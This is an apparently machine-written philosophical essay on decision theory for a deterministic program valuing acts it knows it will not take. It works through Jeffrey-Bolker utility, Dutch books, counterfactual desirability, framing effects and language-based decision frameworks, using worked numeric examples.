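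Savage's framework fails both requirements, but it handles the program without trouble. It gives no probabilities to acts, so the note can't remove the ten from the ranking, and the table still shows that the ten pays more. Joyce can also say that the program should have taken the ten, because he lets an act remain an option even when the agent is certain it won't perform it. But both answers require valuing an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, which austerity was meant to avoid.

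Herrmann could still treat "I should have taken the ten" as a lesson. If the program sees the ten on the table afterwards, it might record that a better bill was available. That record would help if the program is still undecided the next time it faces the two bills. But if it first reads the same note and trusts it as before, it will again rule out taking the ten before it can use the record.

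## Whether the distinctions belong to supposition or to value

An agent that keeps an untaken act in its ranking has to give the act a value. That value combines an opinion about what the act would lead to with an attitude to the result. In symbols,

V(a) = Σ P(o ‖ a) · u(o)

where o ranges over outcomes, P(o ‖ a) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a, and u(o) is the utility of o, meaning how much the agent wants it. In the three-bill case, where the program takes the twenty, let the outcomes be amounts of money and let u(o) be the amount. If the agent is certain that taking the five would bring in five dollars and taking the ten would bring in ten, the two acts are worth 5 and 10. Both act sentences are impossible, so V is hyperintensional. But u only ranks five dollars below ten. The distinction between the impossible sentences comes entirely from P, so the case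 may show that supposing is hyperintensional without showing that desiring is.

Whether u can be intensional depends on how we describe the outcomes. The universe pays 20, so U() = 5 is just as false as A() = 5. If the outcomes were the sentences U() = 5 and U() = 10, an intensional u would have to treat them alike. But u can be intensional if it applies to the amount itself, or to a proposition such as "the machine's owner is five dollars richer", which is true in possible worlds where the machine runs a different program.

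Joyce and Bradley disagree about what the sum measures. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, discusses Joyce's example of someone choosing between birding and surfing who doesn't know whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. The value of birding is

V(bird, binoculars) · P(binoculars ‖ bird) + V(bird, wetsuit) · P(wetsuit ‖ bird)

Suppose an agent is choosing between birding and surfing. Joyce takes the value of birding to be the desirability of the status quo on the supposition that the agent goes birding, and likewise for surfing, so the agent compares the status quo under two suppositions. Bradley thinks the agent compares, from her present standpoint, the situations she expects to reach by birding and by surfing.

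On Joyce's reading, the program supposes "I take the five" but never evaluates it. On Bradley's reading, the program evaluates the situation, which includes the act. It would then need a value for the impossible sentence "I take the five and have five dollars". If the program values only the money, it can avoid this by leaving the act out of the description.

### Values without a utility function

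Jeffrey's formula averages the values of worlds, so it seems to contain a similar split. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, suggests that we can factor out the effect of an agent's beliefs by looking at maximally specific propositions. But in Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so there are no maximally specific propositions to which a separate utility function could apply.

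*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) regards this as an advantage. It argues against "reductive utility", the view that an agent's preferences come from a computable function that assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty would need a function that can find beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski instead attaches values directly to events, which are whatever the agent can think about, including tables and chairs. The values must follow Jeffrey's averaging rule, but the agent never has to evaluate a whole world. A comment on *Probability is real and value is complex* similarly says that the theory constrains expectations without any function for them to be expectations "of".

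Demski's approach also allows preferences that no computable utility function can represent. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the universe's history day by day can return 10 when it finds a press, but if there is none, it will search forever. The agent can still compute an expected value. Say it gives probability 0.2 to never pressing, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on to pressing on the first, second, third and later days. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After two days without a press, pressing and never pressing are equally likely, so the expected value is 0. Since pressing now is worth 10, the agent should press at once.

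A reviewer of Demski's essay doubts that this works in general. Suppose the button gets pressed on day n if a random computer program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite history, but not the probability that the button ever gets pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts. The reviewer also asks what language the events come from and how the agent should update their values. In a later comment, Demski says that the essay combined three separate points into a false dichotomy, and that one can define beliefs and utilities on events without wanting uncomputable preferences.

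If value attaches directly to events, one might think that any distinction between impossible acts must lie in the values themselves. But removing worlds doesn't create such distinctions. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, logically equivalent sentences still describe the same event, and the impossible event still has no value. A program that hasn't refuted A() = 5 or A() = 10 can treat them as different events, and then

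V(A() = 5) = Σ P(U() = u | A() = 5) · V(A() = 5 and U() = u)

where the sum runs over payoffs u. If the last factor depends only on u, the agent cares only about money. The split has then reappeared as a pattern in the agent's values, though the theory has no separate utility function.

Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which two equivalent sentences may have different expected values for a while. This version puts the distinction in the values, because it has no separate utility function that treats equivalent sentences alike. The agent's ignorance could still explain why the values differ.

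We may not be able to tell from preferences alone how much of a difference in value comes from belief. Suppose an agent gives the five and the ten a probability of 0.5 each and values them at 5 and 10. If we multiply the probability of every event by 0.04V + 0.7, where V is the event's value, and divide its value by the same factor, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, and the values about 5.56 and 9.09. The ranking of events stays the same, so we can't use Bolker's conditions to determine which beliefs the agent has. Joyce (1999) thinks it "wrong-headed" to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference.

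The difference may also come from what the sentences mean. Williams (2010), in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, generalizes Jeffrey's theory to sentences that can be partly true. A sentence's desirability is then an average of the worlds' values, with each world weighted by its probability times how true the sentence is there. Suppose two equally likely worlds are worth 10 and 0, and "my friend is happy" is true in the first and borderline in the second. If borderline means half true, the sentence's desirability is 5/0.75, or about 6.67. If borderline counts as false, the desirability is 10. Two people could value each world the same and still disagree about this number. Williams also considers treating attitudes to sentences as basic, and suggests that the two accounts might agree about every action. For the program, this approach helps only if A() = 5 is at least partly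 true in some world. In arithmetic it is false, so all its weights are zero.

### Caring about the act itself

The bills are an easy case because only the money matters in choosing between them. Now suppose a program sells used cars. A buyer asks about the brakes, and the program can lie, tell the truth or say nothing. It values money, but would give up nine dollars to avoid lying.

| Act | Commission in dollars | Value to the program |
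|---|---|---|
| Lie | 10 | 1 |
| Tell the truth | 6 | 6 |
| Say nothing | 2 | 2 |

The program tells the truth, so "I lie" and "I say nothing" are both impossible. A utility function that depended only on money would favour lying, so the lie has to count as part of the outcome. But "I lie and earn ten dollars" and "I say nothing and earn two dollars" are also impossible, so an intensional utility function can't give them different values, and the original problem recurs in the utility function.

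We can avoid this by describing what the program dislikes in more general terms. Bradley argues that propositions can capture attitudes to properties. If I want a pear because it is sweet, the relevant proposition is that the pears are sweet, which is true in a certain set of worlds. Likewise, the program could dislike the buyer hearing a lie. Many possible sellers lie to buyers, so "the buyer hears a lie and the seller earns ten dollars" is possible, and an ordinary utility function can give it a value of 1. The program then only needs to work out that this would be the outcome if A() = lie.

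However, someone who objects to lying usually objects to doing it herself, not just to lies being told. Suppose the program could tell one lie to prevent two other sellers from lying. If it minded all lies equally, it should tell the lie, but a scrupulous program might refuse. The scrupulous program's outcomes would have to record who lied. "The program on this machine lies" is still a possible outcome, because the machine could have run a different program, so the program's desires can remain intensional.

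Facts about the machine can't capture what the program wants if it objects to a mathematical fact about its own function, A. It might want A never to return "lie" for this input, whichever machine runs A and even if no machine does, much as a mathematician might hope that a conjecture is true. If it also preferred A returning "say nothing" to A returning "lie", it would be ranking two arithmetical falsehoods. Such a desire is hyperintensional, but it is an odd interpretation of honesty, because people who object to lying object to somebody telling a lie, not to a function having a certain value.

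Adding features to outcomes can also make decision theory trivial. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) warn in *Counterfactual Desirability* that any choice can look rational if we may invent new consequences at will. They ask for independently plausible principles about which consequences to add, and an explanation of how those consequences relate to the available acts. The buyer's hearing a lie passes this test, since it is clear how lying brings it about.

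Savage's theory ranks every function from states to consequences, so it would also make the program rank an act where the buyer hears a lie that nobody tells. Bradley and Stefánsson think adding features to outcomes is more promising in Jeffrey's theory, though that theory still gives "I lie" no value once that sentence has probability zero.

### Values that depend on what would have happened

The split also assumes that only the actual outcome matters. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption ethical actualism, and reject it. In one of their examples, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. But if the only outcomes are that Ann gets it or that Bob gets it, the value of the coin toss is an average of their values, so it can't exceed both.

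Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. On their account, this is better if Ann would have got it on tails than if Bob would have got it anyway. If the fair cases have a value of 1 and the rigged ones a value of 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while giving the kidney to a chosen patient is worth 0. They treat regret the same way, counting it as worse to win nothing if another choice would certainly have won something.

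To represent these preferences, they replace single worlds with lists of worlds:

⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩

The world w is the actual one, and each of the others is the world that would be actual under some supposition, such as that the coin landed tails. The agent gives each list a probability and a utility, and Jeffrey's formula averages over lists instead of worlds. Two lists can have the same actual world but different values. The valuation is still intensional if we count the lists as the possibilities, because sentences true in the same lists have the same value.

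The model does not extend to impossible suppositions. The world listed for a supposition must be a possible world where the supposition is true, and A() = 5 is not true in any possible world. If we include A() = 5 among the suppositions, we can't complete any list, so even "I take the twenty" has no probability.

Suppose the program values its twenty more highly when it considers the five it avoided. It could include the amount it would otherwise have received as a second number in the outcome, and its utility function could then apply to the pair. But it would still have to suppose something impossible to work out that second number.

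### Preferences between conditional sentences

An agent can also have preferences about conditionals. Seamus Bradley's review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* quotes an example from the book in which a person would prefer it to be true that he would act bravely if a bully confronted him, but predicts that if one did, he would prefer to run. The first preference is about a conditional, and the second is one he would have under the supposition that a bully confronts him.

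Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, proves a theorem about preferences between sentences, including conditional ones. Preferring one sentence to another means preferring to receive the news it conveys. A rational ranking of these sentences determines the agent's probabilities uniquely and the agent's desirabilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Preferences about conditionals can therefore separate belief from desire in a way that Bolker's conditions can't. But ranking sentences does not make the values hyperintensional, because the results for sentences without conditionals obey Jeffrey's axioms, which give equivalent sentences the same value.

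Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the value of a conditional. If we set the zero of the scale so that a tautology is worth 0,

V(if f, then h) = [V(f and h) − V(f)] · P(f)

In the example of the ten that may be a forgery, the average value of the woman's situation was 6.50. On the new scale, taking the ten is worth 7.50 − 6.50 = 1, taking a genuine ten is worth 3.50, and taking a forged ten is worth −6.50. The probability that she takes the ten is 0.60, so "if I take the ten, it is genuine" is worth (3.50 − 1) × 0.60 = 1.50, and "if I take the ten, it is forged" is worth (−6.50 − 1) × 0.60 = −4.50.

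These values shrink as she becomes less likely to take the ten. If her probability of taking it falls to 0.06, the first conditional is worth only 0.15, because news about a bill she will probably leave behind matters little to her. The formula does not apply when the probability is zero. Bradley and Stefánsson note that indicative conditionals of this kind are useless to someone who is sure the antecedent is false, which is why they turned to counterfactuals.

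The theory still assigns a value to conditionals with impossible antecedents, but it assigns them all the same one. In Bradley's logic of conditionals, "if f, then g" and "if f, then h" are equivalent whenever "f and g" is equivalent to "f and h". If f is impossible, both conjunctions are impossible whatever g and h are, so all conditionals that begin with f are equivalent. One of them has a tautology as its consequent, which makes it a tautology in Bradley's logic, so all of them are tautologies and have value 0. If the logic includes enough arithmetic to refute A() = 5, then "if I take the five, I get five dollars" and "if I take the five, I get a million dollars" are both worth 0.

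## What it costs to value equivalent sentences differently

The standard objection to valuing equivalent sentences differently is that a trader can make money from any agent that does it. Suppose S and S′ are equivalent, and a ticket on a sentence pays $10 if that sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent values a ticket on S at $6 and a ticket on S′ at $4, and will buy or sell at those prices. The trader sells the agent a ticket on S and buys a ticket on S′ from it.

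| | Both sentences true | Both sentences false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the ticket on S | −6 | −6 |
| Agent sells the ticket on S′ | +4 | +4 |
| Ticket on S pays the agent | +10 | 0 |
| Agent pays out on S′ | −10 | 0 |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

Neither sentence can be true without the other, so there are no other cases, and the agent loses $2 whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, one can be made against anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms of probability. The axioms require equivalent sentences to have the same probability. Exactly one of S and "not S′" is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities of S′ and "not S′" also add up to 1, so S and S′ must be equally probable.

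### Bets on acts that never happen

In the three-bill case, the program takes the twenty, but values taking the five at 5 and taking the ten at 10. These values are conditional, so turning them into prices requires conditional bets. Let the five-ticket pay whatever the universe pays the program if the program takes the five. If the program takes another bill, the bet is called off and the buyer gets a refund. The ten-ticket works the same way. The program will buy or sell the five-ticket for $5 and the ten-ticket for $10.

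A trader who tries the earlier trick sells the program a ten-ticket for $10 and buys a five-ticket from it for $5. The program then takes the twenty, which cancels both bets, so both sides return the money. The program loses nothing, even though it valued two equivalent sentences differently.

The trader would do no better if the program had not yet decided. With S and S′, the payments on the two tickets cancel out and the trader keeps the difference in price. But the program can take only one bill, so at most one of these tickets is ever in force, and its payment has no other to cancel it. If the program did take the five, the five-ticket would cost $5 and pay $5.

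A trader could instead sell a ten-ticket with no refund. If the program gives taking the ten a probability of 0.01, it will pay 0.01 × 10 dollars, or ten cents, for the ticket. It will lose the ten cents because it is wrong about what it will do. Once it is certain that it will take the twenty, it will pay nothing for such a ticket, even if it still estimates that taking the ten would bring in ten dollars.

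A program can be safe from traders and still have incorrect values. If it valued the five at 7 but took the twenty, the five-ticket would still be void. Bad values cost money by leading to bad choices. A program that values taking the twenty at 0 will take the ten and miss out on ten dollars, even if it never meets a trader, and its low estimate may never be tested.

The sure-loss argument still limits what the program can do. A ticket with no refund that pays $10 if A() = 5 is worthless, so the program loses whatever it pays for one. The program also can't safely give two values to the act it performs. Suppose it values "I take the twenty" at 20 and "I take the bill that is neither the five nor the ten" at 18. When it takes the twenty, tickets conditional on these two sentences are both in force, and a trader can make $2.

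Suppose the program values "I take the five" at 5 and "I take the smallest bill" at 4. The same trick makes the trader a dollar if the program takes the five, and nothing otherwise. While the program is undecided, it risks a loss with no chance of gain, which is a good reason to correct the values. After it has ruled out taking the five, the bets give it no reason to correct them.

### Incoherence without exploitability

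Even for ordinary sentences, it is not clear that being exposed to a sure loss makes an agent irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss occurs only if the two sides place and settle the bets. The agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker could reverse every bet and guarantee the agent a profit. If someone has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth, giving it a probability of one half may be more reasonable than guessing 0 or 1, even though this exposes her to a sure loss. A bookmaker would have to know the answer to exploit her deliberately. Likewise, a trader can guarantee a profit from a program that is still working out its output only by working out that output first.

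Hedden (2013), in *Incoherence without Exploitability*, argues that some agents whose credences violate the axioms are not open to a Dutch book at all. He thinks such agents should still choose by expected utility, multiplying the value of each outcome by their credence in it and adding the results. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in S and also 0.6 in "not S", and a credence of 0.4 in S′ and also 0.4 in "not S′". Buying the ticket on S for x dollars then has an expected utility of

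0.6 × (10 − x) − 0.6 × x = 6 − 1.2x

which is positive if x is less than 5. For the ticket on S′ it is 4 − 0.8x, which is also positive if x is less than 5. The agent therefore prices both tickets at $5, and the trader's trick fails.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, responds to Hedden's objection. An agent that avoids Dutch books may still choose a dominated option, one that is worse than some alternative in every possible world, as the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 does. Suppose one option pays 9 if S is true and 9.10 if it is false, and another pays 10 if S′ is true and 10.10 if it is false. The second is always better, but the agent gives the first an expected utility of 10.86 and the second only 8.04. Pettigrew proves that an agent choosing by expected utility always ranks a dominated option below the option that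 dominates it if and only if its credences are ordinary probabilities multiplied by a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. Such credences still give equivalent sentences the same number.

The three-bill program can meet Pettigrew's condition because it gives A() = 5 and A() = 10 the same credence, zero, and the values 5 and 10 are not credences. His result is a good reason to treat equivalent sentences alike when forming beliefs about the actual world, but it doesn't determine what an untaken act would have been worth.

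### One act under two descriptions

If the only bills on the table are a five and a ten, "I take the five" and "I take the bill that is not the ten" describe the same act. A program might still value the first sentence at 5 and the second at 4, perhaps because the second draws attention to the ten it would give up. This would be a framing effect, in which a change of description changes a value or a choice.

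In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) discuss an experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would be alive after treatment, after one year and after five years. Others read how many would be dead. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second.

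In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) tries to say when such differences are rational. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man may admire Cicero's speeches and not Tully's. The student thinks there were two orators with different speeches, which would justify two opinions. But suppose a customer rates the fit of "the Givenchy dress" above the fit of "the yellow dress" without knowing that they are the same dress. Her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because a famous label would not make a dress fit better. Fisher therefore counts a difference in value as rational only if the agent thinks the descriptions might apply to things that differ in a way that would justify it.

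The program can reasonably value "I take the bill that is not the ten" differently from "I take the five" if it thinks there may be a third bill on the table, but not if it knows there are only two. The values in the three-bill case do not violate Fisher's principle, because taking the five and taking the ten are different acts, although the standard model gives both sentences the same proposition.

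Weirich (2010), in *Utility and framing*, argues that an option's utility is relative to how the option is specified. On this account, framing can affect an option's utility even for a cognitively perfect agent that lacks only empirical information. Suppose the five is on the left and the ten on the right, but the agent can't see which is which and thinks both arrangements equally likely. It values "I take the five" at 5 and "I take the bill on the left" at 7.50, although these are the same act. Weirich rewrites the laws of utility to account for specifications, and the standard laws follow as special cases.

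The hidden-bills example does not need hyperintensional values if the two sentences are true in different possible worlds, as they are when "the bill on the left" means whichever bill is there. Weirich's account goes further by making utility relative to specifications of propositions. But his agent is ignorant only of empirical facts. A deterministic program that has not worked out its output is ignorant of a logical fact, which an agent without cognitive limits would already know. We could still use his idea and give A() = 5 a utility under each description, but we would need another reason to think those utilities are right.

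Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, defends some framing effects as rational even in agents who know that the descriptions are equivalent. He grants that in simple cases a frame merely primes a response, but thinks frames can also help people reflect on complicated decisions by drawing attention to one dimension. He complains that theorists have generalized from easy laboratory cases. His main evidence is what he calls quasi-cyclical preferences.

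Suppose the program that sells used cars has instructions from its employer to reassure buyers about the brakes. It prefers following its instructions to saying nothing, and prefers saying nothing to lying, but it knows that following its instructions means lying. If each preference is worth at least a dollar to it, a trader can exploit it. When it is about to lie, it will pay a dollar to say nothing instead. It will then pay another dollar to follow its instructions, so it is about to lie again and has lost two dollars. The three-bill program has no such cycle. It would pay to switch from the five to the ten and from the ten to the twenty, but not to switch again.

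Lau says in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that such preferences hold only when other things are equal. The program may prefer obeying to staying silent when obeying involves no lie, and staying silent to lying when silence involves no disobedience. These preferences don't conflict, but they don't determine what it should do when obeying requires a lie. Lau adds that if we count frames among the objects of choice, we can accept rational framing effects and still value the same thing in the same way. However, the program can't choose to follow its instructions without also choosing to lie, so it isn't clear there are two objects to choose between.

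Schwarz raises a related problem for a theory that explains framing by shifts in which of an outcome's properties an agent attends to. Those properties would have to be hyperintensional, so an outcome might no longer determine which of them it has. Ivanković (2022), reviewing Bermúdez's book on framing, says that Bermúdez's case seems to rest on an extended conception of framing effects. If so, Bermúdez's examples may show that people can reasonably weigh several aspects of one act, but not that the act has a different value under each description.

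### Choosing between descriptions

A decision theory that starts with states and outcomes has trouble representing framing effects, because it treats two descriptions of one act as the same object. Blume and colleagues start with the descriptions instead. Their agent ranks short programs. Some are primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares", and others have the form "if t then a else b", where a and b are programs. The test t is a sentence built from basic sentences with "and" and "not". The agent also has a theory, which is a set of tests it takes to be true.

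Their main axiom is cancellation. Suppose the only test is "it rains", and compare these two pairs of programs:

- a, and b
- "if it rains then a else b", and "if it rains then b else a"

Each pair gives the agent one a and one b, whether or not it rains. So if the agent likes a at least as much as the first program in the second pair, it must like the other program in that pair at least as much as b. The axiom extends this reasoning to lists of any length, counting only situations consistent with the agent's theory.

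Blume and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies a version of this axiom if and only if we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent the ranking as maximizing expected utility. If the agent can compare every pair of programs, one probability function and one utility function are enough. Otherwise, we may need several.

When each list contains a single program, cancellation requires the agent to be indifferent between programs that are equivalent under its theory. A patient will therefore make the same choice in both versions of the cancer problem if their theory includes the fact that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. Without that fact, the patient may choose differently in the two versions and still satisfy every axiom.

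The framework also has a counterpart to called-off bets. If a test is inconsistent with the agent's theory, the agent doesn't care what a program would do if the test were true. So if the three-bill program's theory refutes A() = 5, the program is indifferent between "if A() = 5 then win $5 else c" and "if A() = 5 then win a million else c". It can still rank the primitive choices "take the five" and "take the ten" however it likes, because the framework doesn't connect these choices to the sentences A() = 5 and A() = 10.

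*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) does connect them. Its primitive acts have the form do(φ), which means that the agent somehow makes the sentence φ true. This doesn't specify what else changes, so an act that raises the minimum wage to $15 might also cause businesses to close. As in Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals, do(φ) takes the agent from its current state to the closest state where φ is true, but Bjorndahl and Halpern infer closeness from the agent's preferences. If the agent is indifferent between making "X or Y" true and making X true, where X and Y are complete descriptions of a state, then X counts as at least as close as Y.

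Their theorem uses cancellation and three further axioms. Under the first, making φ true only in situations where it already holds must be as good as doing nothing. Under the second, if φ could be true in several more specific ways, then in any fully described situation making φ true must be as good as making it true in one of those ways. The third makes closeness transitive. Rankings that satisfy all four axioms have an expected utility representation. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach to sequences of acts.

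Bjorndahl and Halpern say their framework lets an agent react differently to two equivalent statements of a minimum wage law. But their second new axiom rules this out if the statements are logically equivalent in the agent's language. When φ has only one more specific version, and that version is equivalent to φ, the axiom requires that doing one be as good as doing the other. The two wage statements must therefore be built from different basic sentences, so that the language's logic doesn't make them equivalent.

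They also exclude contradictions from the sentences an agent can make true, so they don't have to interpret do(false). If A() = 5 and A() = 10 are basic sentences, propositional logic refutes neither, so the agent can value do(A() = 5) at 5 and do(A() = 10) at 10. If we add arithmetic and the program's code to the logic, both acts are excluded, much as Jeffrey excludes impossible propositions from his ranking.

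These theorems show that an agent can treat equivalent descriptions differently and still maximize expected utility. They don't show that doing so is reasonable, and Blume and colleagues take no position on whether it is. The theorems construct the states to fit the agent's ranking, which is why they can accommodate some odd rankings. Schwarz similarly argues that someone who irrationally prefers x to y still acts as she should, given that desire, when she pays to get x.

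### Keeping the distinctions among act sentences

A cautious agent might try to treat equivalent sentences differently only when they are about its own acts. This is harder than it sounds, because act sentences can be parts of other sentences. If the three-bill program takes the twenty, "I take the five or the twenty" and "I take the ten or the twenty" are both equivalent to "I take the twenty". Suppose the program still gives probabilities of 0.01 to the five, 0.01 to the ten and 0.98 to the twenty. By Jeffrey's formula, the three sentences have the following values:

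| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| I take the twenty | 20 |
| I take the five or the twenty | (0.05 + 19.60)/0.99 ≈ 19.85 |
| I take the ten or the twenty | (0.10 + 19.60)/0.99 ≈ 19.90 |

All three sentences are true, so bets conditional on them take effect. A trader who has worked out the program's output can sell the program a ticket conditional on the first sentence for $20, buy one conditional on the second for $19.85, and make 15 cents. The differences disappear if the program assigns probability zero to taking the five and to taking the ten, and computes their values without dividing by that probability. It can then value taking the five at 5 and taking the ten at 10 without having to value the three true sentences differently, since it values each of them at 20.

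Blume and colleagues describe a way to keep some equivalences and drop others. Their nonstandard interpretations allow any combination of tests to be true in a state, even both t and "not t". A theory that is just a set of tests can't rule this out, because one interpretation makes every test true in every state. They therefore use equations between sets of tests. For instance, the equation {t, ¬t} = {false} means that t and "not t" are never both true in the same state. Their representation theorems still hold, so a modeller can choose which equivalences an agent must respect.

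For the three-bill program, we might keep every equivalence between sentences that do not mention A. Since the universe pays 20, this gives {U() = 5} = {false}. But the program must also represent that it gets five dollars if and only if it takes the five, so we add {A() = 5} = {U() = 5}. Together these equations imply {A() = 5} = {false}. The same reasoning gives {A() = 10} = {false}, so the program can no longer distinguish taking the five from taking the ten.

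To prevent this, we also have to drop the equation that makes U() = 5 false, even though that sentence doesn't mention A. If a copy of the program runs under the name B, we have to do the same for B() = 5, and likewise for any forecast that depends on what A returns. We can't identify all these sentences with a list of words, so the program needs a way to determine what depends on its output.

The program might drop the equivalences only while it works out what an act would lead to, and describe the result in terms that could be true, such as "the machine's owner is five dollars richer". It can then give equivalent sentences the same price whenever it bets on the actual world. The differences affect only the values of acts it will not do, and bets on those acts are always called off.
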